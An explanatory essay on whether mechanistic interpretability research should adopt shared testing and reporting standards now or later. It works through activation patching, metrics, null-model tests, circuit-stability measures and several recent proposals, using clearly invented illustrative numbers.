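# Whether mechanistic interpretability should adopt shared standards now or wait until the field matures

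## What interpretability researchers claim, and what a standard could ask of them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal components and computations. Engineers choose a network's design and training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the method those weights carry out. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the young field's scope and standards as still evolving. Researchers in the field disagree on whether to settle common rules for testing and reporting explanations now or wait.

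### What a mechanistic claim is

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which successive layers update. Every layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Finally, the model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities.

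A mechanistic claim states that particular components produce a particular behaviour in a particular way. These claims are about features and circuits. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that people can recognise and that the activations encode. For example, the activations for the token "dog" may encode "animal" and "has four legs". A circuit is a small part of the network's computation graph that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. The textbook example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose a passage contains "Mr Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off after "Mr D". One attention head records that "urs" came after "D". A second head reads that record and raises the logit of "urs". Such a claim can be wrong about which heads matter, what they do, or which inputs they do it on.

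Researchers reach these claims by several methods, which give different kinds of evidence. In probing, which is older than the field's name, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the activations of one layer. High accuracy can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Without proper baselines, it may not even show that the information is there. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many early probes seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained representations, which such baselines would have exposed.

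Activation patching intervenes on a model by copying an internal value from one run into another to see how the output changes. Circuit discovery applies such interventions across the whole network and keeps the components that matter for the behaviour being studied. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used patching to find a circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Programs can now do much of this search. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the search exploratory and distinguish it from confirmatory work, where a researcher replaces the internal values of everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour persists. That check measures faithfulness, which is how closely the proposed explanation reproduces what the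 full model does.

Single neurons often make poor units of analysis, because one neuron may respond to things as different as cats and cars (Bereska and Gavves, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024). One response is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Unlike probes, SAEs don't need labelled examples (*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, 2026). But somebody must then work out what each feature stands for, and testing that interpretation causally takes a lot of resources.

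Finally, steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction while the model runs. If this makes the replies more polite, the direction can control politeness, but the result doesn't show whether the model relies on that direction when it isn't being steered.

### One patch, worked through

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs. The first takes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second takes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and records the output. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the stored clean value. A common yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Take invented numbers: 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt, and 2 after patching. Then

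(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4,

and the patch restores three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the clean result in full. Scores outside that range can occur. Even this small formula leaves room for choice: *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a language model that is not a transformer, uses the absolute value of the denominator, so that on prompts the model gets wrong a higher score does not reward making it more wrong.

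On this pair of prompts, restoring the clean value in this one place is enough to recover most of the preference for "Paris". This is a causal result, which no probe could have established.

Restoring a component's clean value in a corrupted run can recover the behavior without showing that the model needs the component. To test that, Heimersheim and Nanda prescribe the reverse experiment, which puts the corrupted value into the clean run and checks whether performance drops. The two experiments can disagree. If either of two components is enough on its own, restoring one helps but breaking one has no effect. When both are required, breaking one does harm, and restoring only one doesn't help. Backup heads complicate the results in real models because they become active when another head fails. One study they cite found that the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

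A score of 3/4 also doesn't mean that a component does three quarters of the work. The stored value of a component late in the network already reflects the clean results of everything before it, so an early component and a late one that reads from it could each score 3/4.

The choice of prompts also limits the finding. Both prompts ask for a place, so any part of the model that determines that the answer is a city behaves alike in both runs, and the patch cannot reveal it. The experiment provides no evidence about other kinds of prompts.

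The metric can also mislead. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Paris" a logit of 10 and "Rome" 11, and the patched run gives them 10 and 8. The logit difference goes from −1 to 2 and the score is again 3/4, but the patch only lowered the logit for "Rome". A patch that damages the model indiscriminately can have this effect, because the corrupted run favours the wrong answer to begin with. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual answers as well.

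### Five things called a standard

A standard could address each of those gaps, but people use "standard" to mean at least five different things. Here is what each would involve in the example.

| Kind of standard | What it would ask of the patching study | How the study could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | State the prompts, the corruption method, the component and the metric | By leaving one out; no result can break the rule |
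| Required test | Run the reverse experiment and report the outcome | By skipping it |
| Fixed threshold | Restore at least 90% of the gap | By scoring 75% |
| Shared benchmark | Try the method on common models and tasks with common scoring | By ranking below other methods |
| Formal standard | Follow a document from a standards body such as ISO | By departing from its text |

A formal standard is distinguished by who issues it and the procedure they follow. It may contain disclosure rules, tests or thresholds. A minimal practice, the term for much of what researchers now propose, is a disclosure rule or required test that authors can skip if they explain why.

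Researchers already use numerical cut-offs in their papers, but they choose their own. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) measures a circuit's size by the number of components needed to explain 90% of a model's prediction. Zhang and Nanda counted an attention head as detected when its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, and their results show how such a cut-off can mislead. Two heads in the "John and Mary" circuit push against the correct answer. With probability as the metric, the rule missed one of them because its effect of −0.022 was only about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean (mean 0.003, standard deviation 0.015). The corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and a negative effect could be detected only if it fell between −0.03 and −0.027. Logit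 difference has no such limit, and with that metric both heads were detected. A standard that fixed the two-deviation cut-off but not the metric would not have prevented the error.

Benchmarks pose a different difficulty because somebody must know the right answer. Bereska and Gavves point to Tracr, a tool that builds transformers from known programs, as one source of ground truth. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

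### Drafting, recommending, enforcing

Any standard involves three decisions, which debates about timing tend to conflate. Drafting means writing the text. Recommending means that a workshop, journal or professional group advises researchers to follow it. Enforcing means that someone with power over publication, money or deployment attaches a consequence to ignoring it. Zhang and Nanda drafted a text and, as individual researchers, did something like recommending it. They gave their colleagues non-binding advice to swap in a similar prompt instead of adding random noise, and to prefer the logit difference to probability.

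One can consistently want draft standards this year and oppose enforcing them for the next ten. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), one of several current proposals, proposes that guidelines grow out of continuous community review. It leaves open several problems for adoption by regulators, including how to balance minimal requirements against freedom of method and how to enforce anything without stifling innovation. These are objections to careless adoption by regulators, and much weaker objections to drafting standards.

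### Whom a standard would address

Recommending or enforcing a standard requires knowing whom it applies to, and the field's name does little to settle that. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrow technical meaning is research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network, and the broad technical meaning is any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural meaning is work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural meaning is all interpretability research, especially on language models. A probing study with no intervention fits the broad technical meaning, which Rai and colleagues adopt, but not the narrow one. Whether a rule for "mechanistic" papers covered that study would therefore depend on which meaning the reader used.

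The cultural meanings come from two communities with separate histories. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of neural language models by 2016. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018 and a track at their main conference in 2020. That year Chris Olah, who was then studying image models with a group at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an output. In 2021 his group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. The community that grew around this work attracted many people who feared catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 its members shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, and a few argued against publishing at all. NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing known tools and overlooking earlier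 baselines.

Since then the groups have moved closer, and many language researchers have taken up the label. But a conference can enforce a rule only on the work people submit to it, and part of this field developed outside conferences.

### How the calls for standards arose

Calls for rigour in interpretability predate the term "mechanistic interpretability". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote about interpretable models in general and objected that evaluation rested largely on a feeling of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted evaluation into three levels: experts performing the real task, lay people performing a simplified one, and formal proxies, such as sparsity, with no people involved. They mainly asked that the evaluation match the claim. They also asked researchers to describe what the problem formulation leaves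 out, the level of evaluation, and the relevant features of the task and method. In present terms, the second request is a disclosure rule without a threshold. They touched on timing too, allowing that proxies may suit a method that is not yet mature.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) moved the discussion from definitions and aims to daily practice. It used flaws already found in several popular techniques as case studies of how such flaws arise. Zhang and Nanda took a comparable step for patching in 2023. They observed that each paper tended to choose its own corruption method and metric, and complained of a "lack of standardization". Their results depended on the corruption method. When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, corruption by random noise produced a peak two to five times as high as corruption by a similar prompt.

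In a section of their 2024 review called "Setting Standards", Bereska and Gavves object to papers that rely on a few convincing examples, and ask for metrics, benchmarks and test models with known circuits. They also want researchers to test their explanations on unfamiliar inputs, and to replace a component with the simpler mechanism they believe it implements. The review does not set a pass mark for these tests. It also describes the notion of a feature as "central yet elusive" and the field as pre-paradigmatic, which is the usual reason for waiting to adopt standards. These views are compatible, but probably only if the rules for testing claims about features do not depend on one definition of a feature.

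## How minimal standards without fixed thresholds would work

Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 set out rules for mechanistic claims without setting a single threshold that every claim must meet. The least demanding would add a few paragraphs to a paper, while the most demanding would require repeated training runs and experiments with human volunteers. Michael Lan, Narmeen Fatimah Oozeer and Fazl Barez helped write two of the proposals, so the four are not fully independent.

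### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that any interpretability paper making a causal claim disclose the assumptions behind it. They distinguish validating an explanation from identifying it. A validation metric such as faithfulness records what happened when researchers intervened on the model. To conclude that the result singles out one mechanism, researchers need further assumptions that the metric doesn't test.

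For activation patching, they list three assumptions. Circuit completeness means the chosen components account for every causal pathway. Pathway exclusivity means the patch doesn't switch on a dormant parallel circuit. Metric sufficiency means the measured number reflects the property the claim is about. Work with sparse autoencoders often makes a different assumption, that the learned features are the model's own units rather than one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. Steering with a feature can show that the feature affects the output, but it gives no evidence for that assumption.

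The disclosure norm has five items:

1. The abstract states whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If the abstract makes a causal claim, the authors name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. A numbered section in the main text lists the assumptions. For each one, the authors state what it asserts, why they find it plausible and what evidence they have.
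4. For each core assumption, the authors provide a test that could falsify it, an analysis of how the conclusions change when it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The last option in item 4 makes the norm easy to meet, because a paper can comply without a new experiment. When Lin and Liu summarise their position, they are stricter and want authors to "test or stress at least one core assumption". A conference that adopted the norm would have to choose between the two versions.

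Lin and Liu use the GPT-2 circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences as an example. Under the norm, the paper's abstract would have made a causal claim, supported by patching and conditional on completeness and exclusivity. The main text would have listed three assumptions: the circuit contains all the routes by which the model finds the name, patching activates no parallel route, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. The researchers would have tested the first two. Lin and Liu also criticize the original paper for not addressing parallel routes. This seems unfair, since they say themselves that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues diagnosed that problem a year later. The better argument for the norm is that readers of the original paper would have seen the assumption stated and known what to check.

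Lin and Liu let authors who don't want to comply describe their findings without causal words. This addresses the complaint that some interpretability work is engineering and not causal science. But it also makes it easy for authors to imply causation without meeting the standard, because readers may still take "these heads are associated with the behaviour" as a causal claim. Lin and Liu also concede the risk of boilerplate. They want guidance that helps reviewers tell substantive statements from perfunctory ones, and they supply templates for each method, but the templates could just as easily make perfunctory statements quicker to write.

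### Minimal practices, or an estimate of the doubt

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, which appeared at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, proposes guidelines that would include tests as well as disclosure. It gives examples rather than a finished list. One would have researchers run their method on a null baseline and confirm that the result gets worse. Others would have them try several sets of prompts when patching, follow up a probe with an intervention, or check that a sparse autoencoder finds the same feature in several training runs.

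Its rules for writing guidelines matter more than its sample guidelines. A guideline should define only the minimum an experiment needs, and its supporters should justify it with argument and evidence. It can be one sentence or several pages long. Auditors shouldn't treat a set of guidelines as a definitive test of correctness, and people should try out and refine the system before anyone relies on it.

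A researcher would open a "Proposed Guideline" page on a public platform and argue, for instance, that circuit studies should run a certain test because an earlier study found it important. Other researchers would then dispute the proposal with their own evidence. One might post a small result that exposes a flaw in the earlier study, and another might support the objection with a second study. A professional auditing body would consult these arguments when choosing its rules and could follow later changes on the page.

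The first two stages consist of drafting, and the third leaves recommending and enforcing standards to somebody else. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* mentions voting on rules but doesn't specify what it takes for a proposal to be adopted, and it lists governance as an unsolved problem. The platform also had no community of users when the paper was written.

They answer several objections. One is that standards could stifle creativity or impose arbitrary requirements on research agendas they don't suit, and that researchers who see no benefit will ignore them. The authors reply that each guideline must be light and justified, and that the community should remove any that turns out to be arbitrary. This deals reasonably well with arbitrary rules, but on adoption they say only that they expect researchers to value guidelines that strengthen their claims. Some of the sample guidelines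 are also hard to call minimal. One would require researchers to rerun published experiments with small perturbations, and another would require every confirmed claim to hold on unfamiliar kinds of input.

A second objection is that nobody can define good practice precisely enough. For instance, the thresholds for deciding whether steering "works" may suit one case and no other. The proposal's central answer is that researchers should follow minimal practices or, where they don't or can't because of a technical barrier, estimate how uncertain their claim is. For steering, the minimal practice would be to test on benchmarks that represent real use, such as coding tasks. A steering method without such a test would be labeled "largely uncertain".

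Under this arrangement, a missing step lowers the standing of a claim but doesn't exclude the paper. A research group that lacks the resources to run a test can still publish, and readers learn what is missing. The field also doesn't have to agree on a number that separates good steering from bad.

The estimate itself is the weak point, because the paper doesn't settle who makes it or on what scale, and "largely uncertain" is a verbal label. An appendix sketches software that would combine pieces of evidence by weighted logical rules and then grade how close a circuit is to minimal, with cut-offs such as 0.95 and 0.90. The paper presents these scores as suggestions for people to verify, but the cut-offs bring back the kind of threshold that the main text avoids. A simpler tool uses a language model to read an explanation and mark ten items as present or absent. On a toy account of the "John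 and Mary" circuit, it marked eight items as present and two as absent. The missing items were repeating the analysis with other random seeds and exploring ties in pruning, where two components look equally dispensable and the order of removal may decide which one stays. The tool reads only the written explanation, so it can't detect whether the researchers ran a test badly.

### An invented audit of a heart-attack model

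The same paper works through an imaginary audit of a mostly sound study. Clinicians use a model to detect signs of a heart attack in short descriptions of patients. Researchers apply activation patching and conclude that particular components do the reasoning behind the high-risk flag. If the conclusion is correct, developers could adjust those components when clinical guidelines change, without retraining the whole model.

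The auditors first define the behaviour as labelling a description urgent when it mentions symptoms such as chest pressure and pain radiating down the arm. They fix the model version, random seeds, hardware, code and test set so that differences in setup can't explain any discrepancy. They read the corrupted prompts and confirm that these replace key symptoms with realistic alternatives, remain fluent and reduce correct urgent labels. Next they retrace the search from whole layers down to single heads and word positions, and rerun the clean, corrupted and patched states. They also reproduce the main plots on held-out prompts with new seeds, and all their results agree with the paper.

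The researchers measured success only by the probability of the "urgent" label, so the auditors next recompute the results with the logit difference Δℓ ("urgent" minus "non-urgent"). Several components that had looked important now have a negligible or even negative effect. Patching them had raised the probability of "urgent" through incidental shifts in the rest of the output distribution. The auditors conclude that the central claim fails and that clinicians can't yet use the study. They ask the researchers to repeat it with metrics chosen and registered in advance.

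The audit comes without numbers, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose that in the corrupted run "urgent" has a logit of 1, "non-urgent" 2, and a third possible word, "unclear", 3. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so the probability of "urgent" is

e¹ / (e¹ + e² + e³) = 2.72 / 30.19 = 0.09.

Now a patch lowers the logit for "unclear" to 0 and changes nothing else. The probability of "urgent" almost triples, to 2.72/11.11, or 0.24. But Δℓ is −1 in both runs, and the model still gives "non-urgent" a higher probability than "urgent".

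The example depends on the third word. If a model can only answer "urgent" or "non-urgent", the probability of "urgent" rises exactly when Δℓ rises, so the two metrics agree on the direction of the effect for any single description. The imagined audit therefore suits a language model, which spreads probability over thousands of words, better than a classifier with two outputs.

This study would have satisfied a rule that only required authors to name their metric. Lin and Liu's norm would also have required them to defend the metric as sufficient, though a confident sentence might have been enough. The auditors found the fault by recomputing the result. Their preferred metric also has a weakness, because a patch can improve the logit difference merely by lowering the wrong answer's logit, as the earlier example with "Paris" and "Rome" showed. The general checklist accompanying the audit has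 a sounder rule, which is to repeat the analysis with alternative metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts.

### Reporting an explanation as an estimate

The third proposal, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), treats an explanation as a statistical estimate with uncertainty. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of tests, still found brain regions that predicted social emotions. Interpretability methods can likewise return plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

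The recommended workflow, from which the authors exempt exploratory work, begins with declaring the target. Researchers state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, which questions an explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. In a circuit study, the question is usually what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated, meaning switched off or replaced by a neutral value. The candidates are parts of the computation graph. The error of a candidate e, averaged over the questions q, is

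L(e) = average over q of D(the model's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The smallest L that any candidate can reach is the residual risk. If it stays high, no explanation of the permitted kind fits well, even the winner.

The next question is identifiability, meaning whether only one candidate reaches the minimum. An appendix gives a small example where this fails. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. With B switched off, the circuit containing only A still gives the right output every time. The same holds for B alone and for both together, so all three circuits have zero error. Requiring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because A alone and B alone are equally small and symmetric.

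Further interventions can identify the right circuit. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1. The circuit containing only B leaves out A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the output correctly in every case. A researcher who had run only the first test should report that either node is enough and that the evidence doesn't distinguish between the circuits. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates, so researchers may often have to report their results this way.

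Researchers then estimate uncertainty, compare the result with null models, and state the scope of the claim, including the alternatives they couldn't exclude. They don't have to use the notation, but they should be able to state their choices. They can still choose a target that favours their preferred explanation, but the workflow requires them to disclose that choice.

The comparison with null models has an exact form. Researchers choose a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it on the trained model. They build B null models, for instance by randomising the weights B times, and apply the whole method to each. (This B is a count and has nothing to do with the node above.) Then

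p = (1 + number of null results at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the real result among the draws, so p cannot be zero. With 20 null models, none of which matches the real result, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the customary 0.05. If one null model matches it, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

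The test controls false positives for any number of null models B, and a larger B allows smaller p-values and gives the test more power. Twenty null models are enough for one test at the 0.05 level, but studies often run several tests. A researcher who tests twelve layers and divides 0.05 by 12 to correct for this needs a p-value of about 0.0042 or less, which requires at least 239 null models. The 0.05 level is itself a conventional fixed threshold, and researchers can report p-values without it.

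*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google, predicted sentiment far better than guessing. But no layer's probe did clearly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The comparison isolates the contribution of training. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because the words themselves carry much of it and it survives a pass through random layers.

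The choice of null model therefore affects what the test means. In a third experiment, on whether a small language model encodes where places are, the researchers randomised the transformer layers but kept the trained word embeddings, so they could see what the later layers added to the geography already in the embeddings. Readers given a p-value without a description of the null model could not tell which question the researchers had tested.

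### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues make the most demanding of the four proposals, which is that researchers evaluate a method along five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness is how closely the importance scores a method assigns match the effects researchers measure by intervening. Completeness is the share of the behaviour that the identified components account for. Stability is how well the results hold up when the random seed, settings or wording change. Causal validity is whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. Human interpretability is how much better people can predict or repair the model when they have the explanation.

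The framework gives formulas for each. Suppose a model completes 90% of a set of prompts correctly. With a proposed circuit ablated it manages 30%, and with everything except the circuit ablated it manages 72%. Then

necessity = 1 − 0.30/0.90 = 0.67, and sufficiency = 0.72/0.90 = 0.80.

Researchers should compare both numbers with those for random sets of components of the same size. Otherwise, a necessity of 0.67 could simply mean that removing any set of that many components would disrupt the behavior.

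Specificity is harder to interpret because it depends on how many control behaviours a study includes. It is an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and the controls. If the effect on the target is 2 and the effect on a single control is 0.5, specificity is 2/2.5, or 0.8. If a second study of the same circuit includes three more controls with the same effect, specificity falls to 2/4, or 0.5. A fixed pass mark of 0.7 would accept the first study and reject the second, even though the second is more thorough.

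The protocol has five steps. Researchers define the model, behaviour and tests, choose baselines such as random directions or single neurons, apply the method with varied seeds and settings, evaluate all five dimensions, and report all the results, including failures. Priorities differ by method. For example, cross-seed agreement matters for sparse autoencoders, and side effects matter for steering. Barez and colleagues concede that any thresholds may be arbitrary and that the full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies, and they call the framework a starting point for standardisation. The framework also contains a threshold, since one measure of completeness counts the inputs on which an intervention has a "meaningful" effect, and someone has to decide how large an effect must be to count.

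### Computing the stability of a circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, who also co-wrote the dead-salmon paper, give a detailed procedure for measuring the stability of circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026). They use a bootstrap to measure how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts in the dataset.

They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, putting each prompt back after drawing it. Some prompts then appear several times and others not at all. From five prompts, one draw might give the second twice, the third once and the fifth twice. They run the entire discovery procedure on the new dataset, record the circuit, and repeat this for 100 datasets. A hundred circuits form 4,950 pairs. For each pair they compute the Jaccard index,

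J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit,

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. The mean over all pairs summarises structural stability. They also compute each circuit's error, defined as the share of prompts on which its output differs from the full model's, and report how much that varies. Two circuits with few common edges may both reproduce the model well, so neither number can replace the other.

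The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty that comes from sampling prompts. In the heart-attack study, the probability metric might have selected the same wrong components in every resample and scored close to 1. This limits the arrangement in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. If researchers have not tested their metric or a parallel pathway, resampling the data will not measure the resulting uncertainty. The best available estimate of that uncertainty is probably a written statement of what remains untested.

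### Testing the 0.8 bar

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a mean Jaccard index above 0.8, from at least 100 resamples, could serve as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They call the number tentative and want the community to discuss it. A paper could still be acceptable if its circuit fell short, but it would need to include caveats about the circuit's structure. In their own experiments, the average Jaccard index under bootstrap resampling was 0.56.

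A fixed similarity threshold is harder for small circuits to meet, because each differing edge lowers their score more. If two circuits have k edges each, and each has s edges the other lacks, they share k − s of k + s distinct edges, so their Jaccard similarity is J = (k − s)/(k + s). Two 6-edge circuits that differ by one swapped edge score 5/7, or 0.71, which is below the threshold. Two 100-edge circuits that differ by one swapped edge score 99/101, or 0.98.

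| Edges in each circuit | J after one swap | Most swaps that keep J above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 33 | 0.94 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 11 |

The bar is defensible in that the index is meant to reflect shares, and one edge in six is a larger share than one in a hundred. But small circuits can't differ by a small share. Two circuits of equal size with fewer than ten edges each must match perfectly to exceed 0.8. Because the bar applies to the mean, a six-edge circuit can still pass if slightly more than 30% of the pairs are identical and the rest differ by one swap. Even so, a single borderline edge that appears in only some of the circuits can determine whether the result passes.

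Such small circuits are common in this work. When Méloux and colleagues varied their method's settings on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the circuits for three tasks ranged in size from 3 to 33. Five of the seven circuits for the "John and Mary" task had a size below 9.

Large circuits have the opposite problem, because even a useless method can pass. If a method discards a tenth of a network's edges at random, two circuits it produces will share about 81% of the network's edges and together contain about 99%. Their Jaccard index is then roughly 0.82, which is high enough to pass. A researcher could therefore meet the standard by loosening the selection rule and keeping more edges, but the circuit would lose some of the simplicity that makes it worth having.

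The index also weights all edges equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit might have a stable core and a fluctuating periphery. Reporting the circuit's size alongside the value avoids some of these errors. From "mean J of 0.71, six edges", a reader can infer that the typical difference may be a single swapped edge. For a hundred-edge circuit, the same value would mean about 17 swaps, which is more worrying. Listing how often each edge recurred would be better still, because it would show whether the variation is confined to one doubtful connection.

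### What is lost without a cut-off

Authors can report all of this and still overclaim. Suppose a paper reports a mean Jaccard index of 0.35 in an appendix but claims in its abstract to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour. It would still satisfy a rule that only requires reporting. A fixed threshold would let a reviewer object to the abstract by pointing to the number, instead of having to argue that 0.35 is too low for this circuit and this claim, which the authors can dispute. Setting the threshold in advance also stops authors from deciding what counts as good enough after they have seen their results.

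The proposals try to close this gap by tying the wording of claims to the results. Lin and Liu's fifth item makes authors explain how their conclusions depend on their assumptions, the dead-salmon workflow requires a statement of scope, and the label "largely uncertain" is attached to the claim itself. Each of these works only if someone compares the abstract with the evidence.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* offers a compromise in one of its sample guidelines, which requires a circuit to preserve the model's behaviour within a tolerance that the researchers set beforehand. This commits researchers to a threshold while letting them choose one that suits the case. They could choose a lenient tolerance, but they would have to do so openly and before they knew the result.

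### Who could apply the rules, and at what cost

Conferences are the most obvious place to start. Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading machine-learning conferences, to add their five items to the checklists that authors already complete. This would add some work for authors and reviewers. Applying the items consistently would be harder, since Lin and Liu's own two coders often disagreed on whether informal caveats counted as disclosure. A conference could begin by recommending the items without considering them in acceptance decisions.

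The amount of computation the statistical checks need depends heavily on the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that it can be small even for large models. Some null models, such as a random rotation of the activations at one layer, take a single run of the model or less, and a bootstrap can reuse stored activations. When a method averages scores over prompts, researchers can compute each prompt's scores once and repeat only the averaging and selection.

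Scoring every edge exactly by intervention takes two runs of the model for each edge on each prompt, so a graph with 30,000 edges and 100 prompts would need six million runs. Méloux and colleagues therefore used faster approximations for most of their work, though these add their own errors. Checking a sparse autoencoder across seeds means training it several times. Barez and colleagues' fifth dimension requires researchers to recruit and test people, which is slow and expensive at any model size.

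An audit like the one in the heart-attack example also requires access to the model's weights, code and test data. A hospital's auditor or a regulator could demand these as a condition of use, but an unpaid conference reviewer would seldom have time to rerun the experiments even with full access. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* concedes that exhaustive testing of the largest models takes too much computation to be practical. The option of stating the uncertainty would matter most for these models, since a strict list of required tests would exclude everyone except the companies that can pay for them.

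## The arguments for starting now and for waiting

The dispute over timing concerns rules that most researchers could follow today, since a rule that only the richest companies could follow would be a bad one at any time. The two sides often argue about different decisions. Most arguments for starting now support drafting a standard, while most arguments for waiting are objections to enforcing one. Several of the writers whose arguments support waiting never call for it themselves.

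### Organising the work before it spreads

One argument for starting now is that the field is growing quickly, its researchers choose their own methods and metrics, and making their results comparable later would take more work than agreeing on a common form early. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* uses this argument to answer an objection it lists as View 4, that the field is too young for standards and that premature formalisation could discourage exploration. The paper argues that a field that waits may become "too vast and heterogeneous to organize retroactively". It proposes open discussion and successive drafts rather than a finished framework. It argues that the early drafts would be flawed but useful, because they would show where researchers disagree and leave a record of arguments and revisions.

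Zhang and Nanda's complaint that each patching paper tended to pick its own metric supports the second premise. The third is an assertion, since its authors name no field that waited too long and couldn't catch up, and they don't estimate how much harm late organisation would do. A defender of waiting can also use this premise to argue the opposite. If a standard sets the wrong definition, that definition also spreads through software, checklists and habit, and somebody later has to undo it.

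The harm from delay depends on the kind of rule. A threshold can wait, because researchers can apply a new cut-off to old results if the old papers describe their methods. Delaying reporting rules does more harm, because missing information is harder to recover. If a patching paper omits its corrupted prompts and the code is lost, a later standard cannot make its results comparable with those of other studies.

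A rough calculation shows what the case for early disclosure depends on. Suppose it takes authors *h* hours to state the details of a study, it takes someone else *r* hours to reconstruct them later, and a share *s* of papers will eventually need this. Disclosure saves time overall when

s × r > h.

With invented values of 2 hours to disclose a paper's methods and 40 hours to reconstruct them, a disclosure rule saves time if more than one paper in twenty needs reconstruction. That threshold is low, so the rule should save time unless the form takes much longer to fill in. Requiring an experiment that takes a week would save time only if far more papers needed reconstruction.

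### Newcomers and scattered advice

Experienced researchers know many of the ways these experiments go wrong, but much of that knowledge is in forum comments, chat servers, social-media threads and private messages, where newcomers rarely find it and where it can disappear. Newcomers therefore spend months on studies with avoidable faults, so somebody should collect the advice into guidelines. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* gives the example of a forum comment about the "John and Mary" circuit. A researcher had retested the circuit with another method, causal scrubbing, and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. The comment also expressed uncertainty about how to interpret the numbers. Someone who read only the published paper would not learn about the retest or the uncertainty over its results.

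The authors add that conference reviewers from outside the field could consult guidelines. They also believe that leading researchers check their own work rigorously, but that the same can't be assumed of the wider community. They cite two careful studies as examples but don't compare error rates between established groups and newcomers.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has already published advice on becoming an interpretability researcher, and a public course called ARENA teaches the methods. The authors praise both but object that neither provides for auditing a finished study. That is true, but it doesn't address the needs of newcomers, who mainly need a manual. A manual doesn't require a vote or official standing, so the argument about newcomers supports drafting standards but gives little support to enforcing them.

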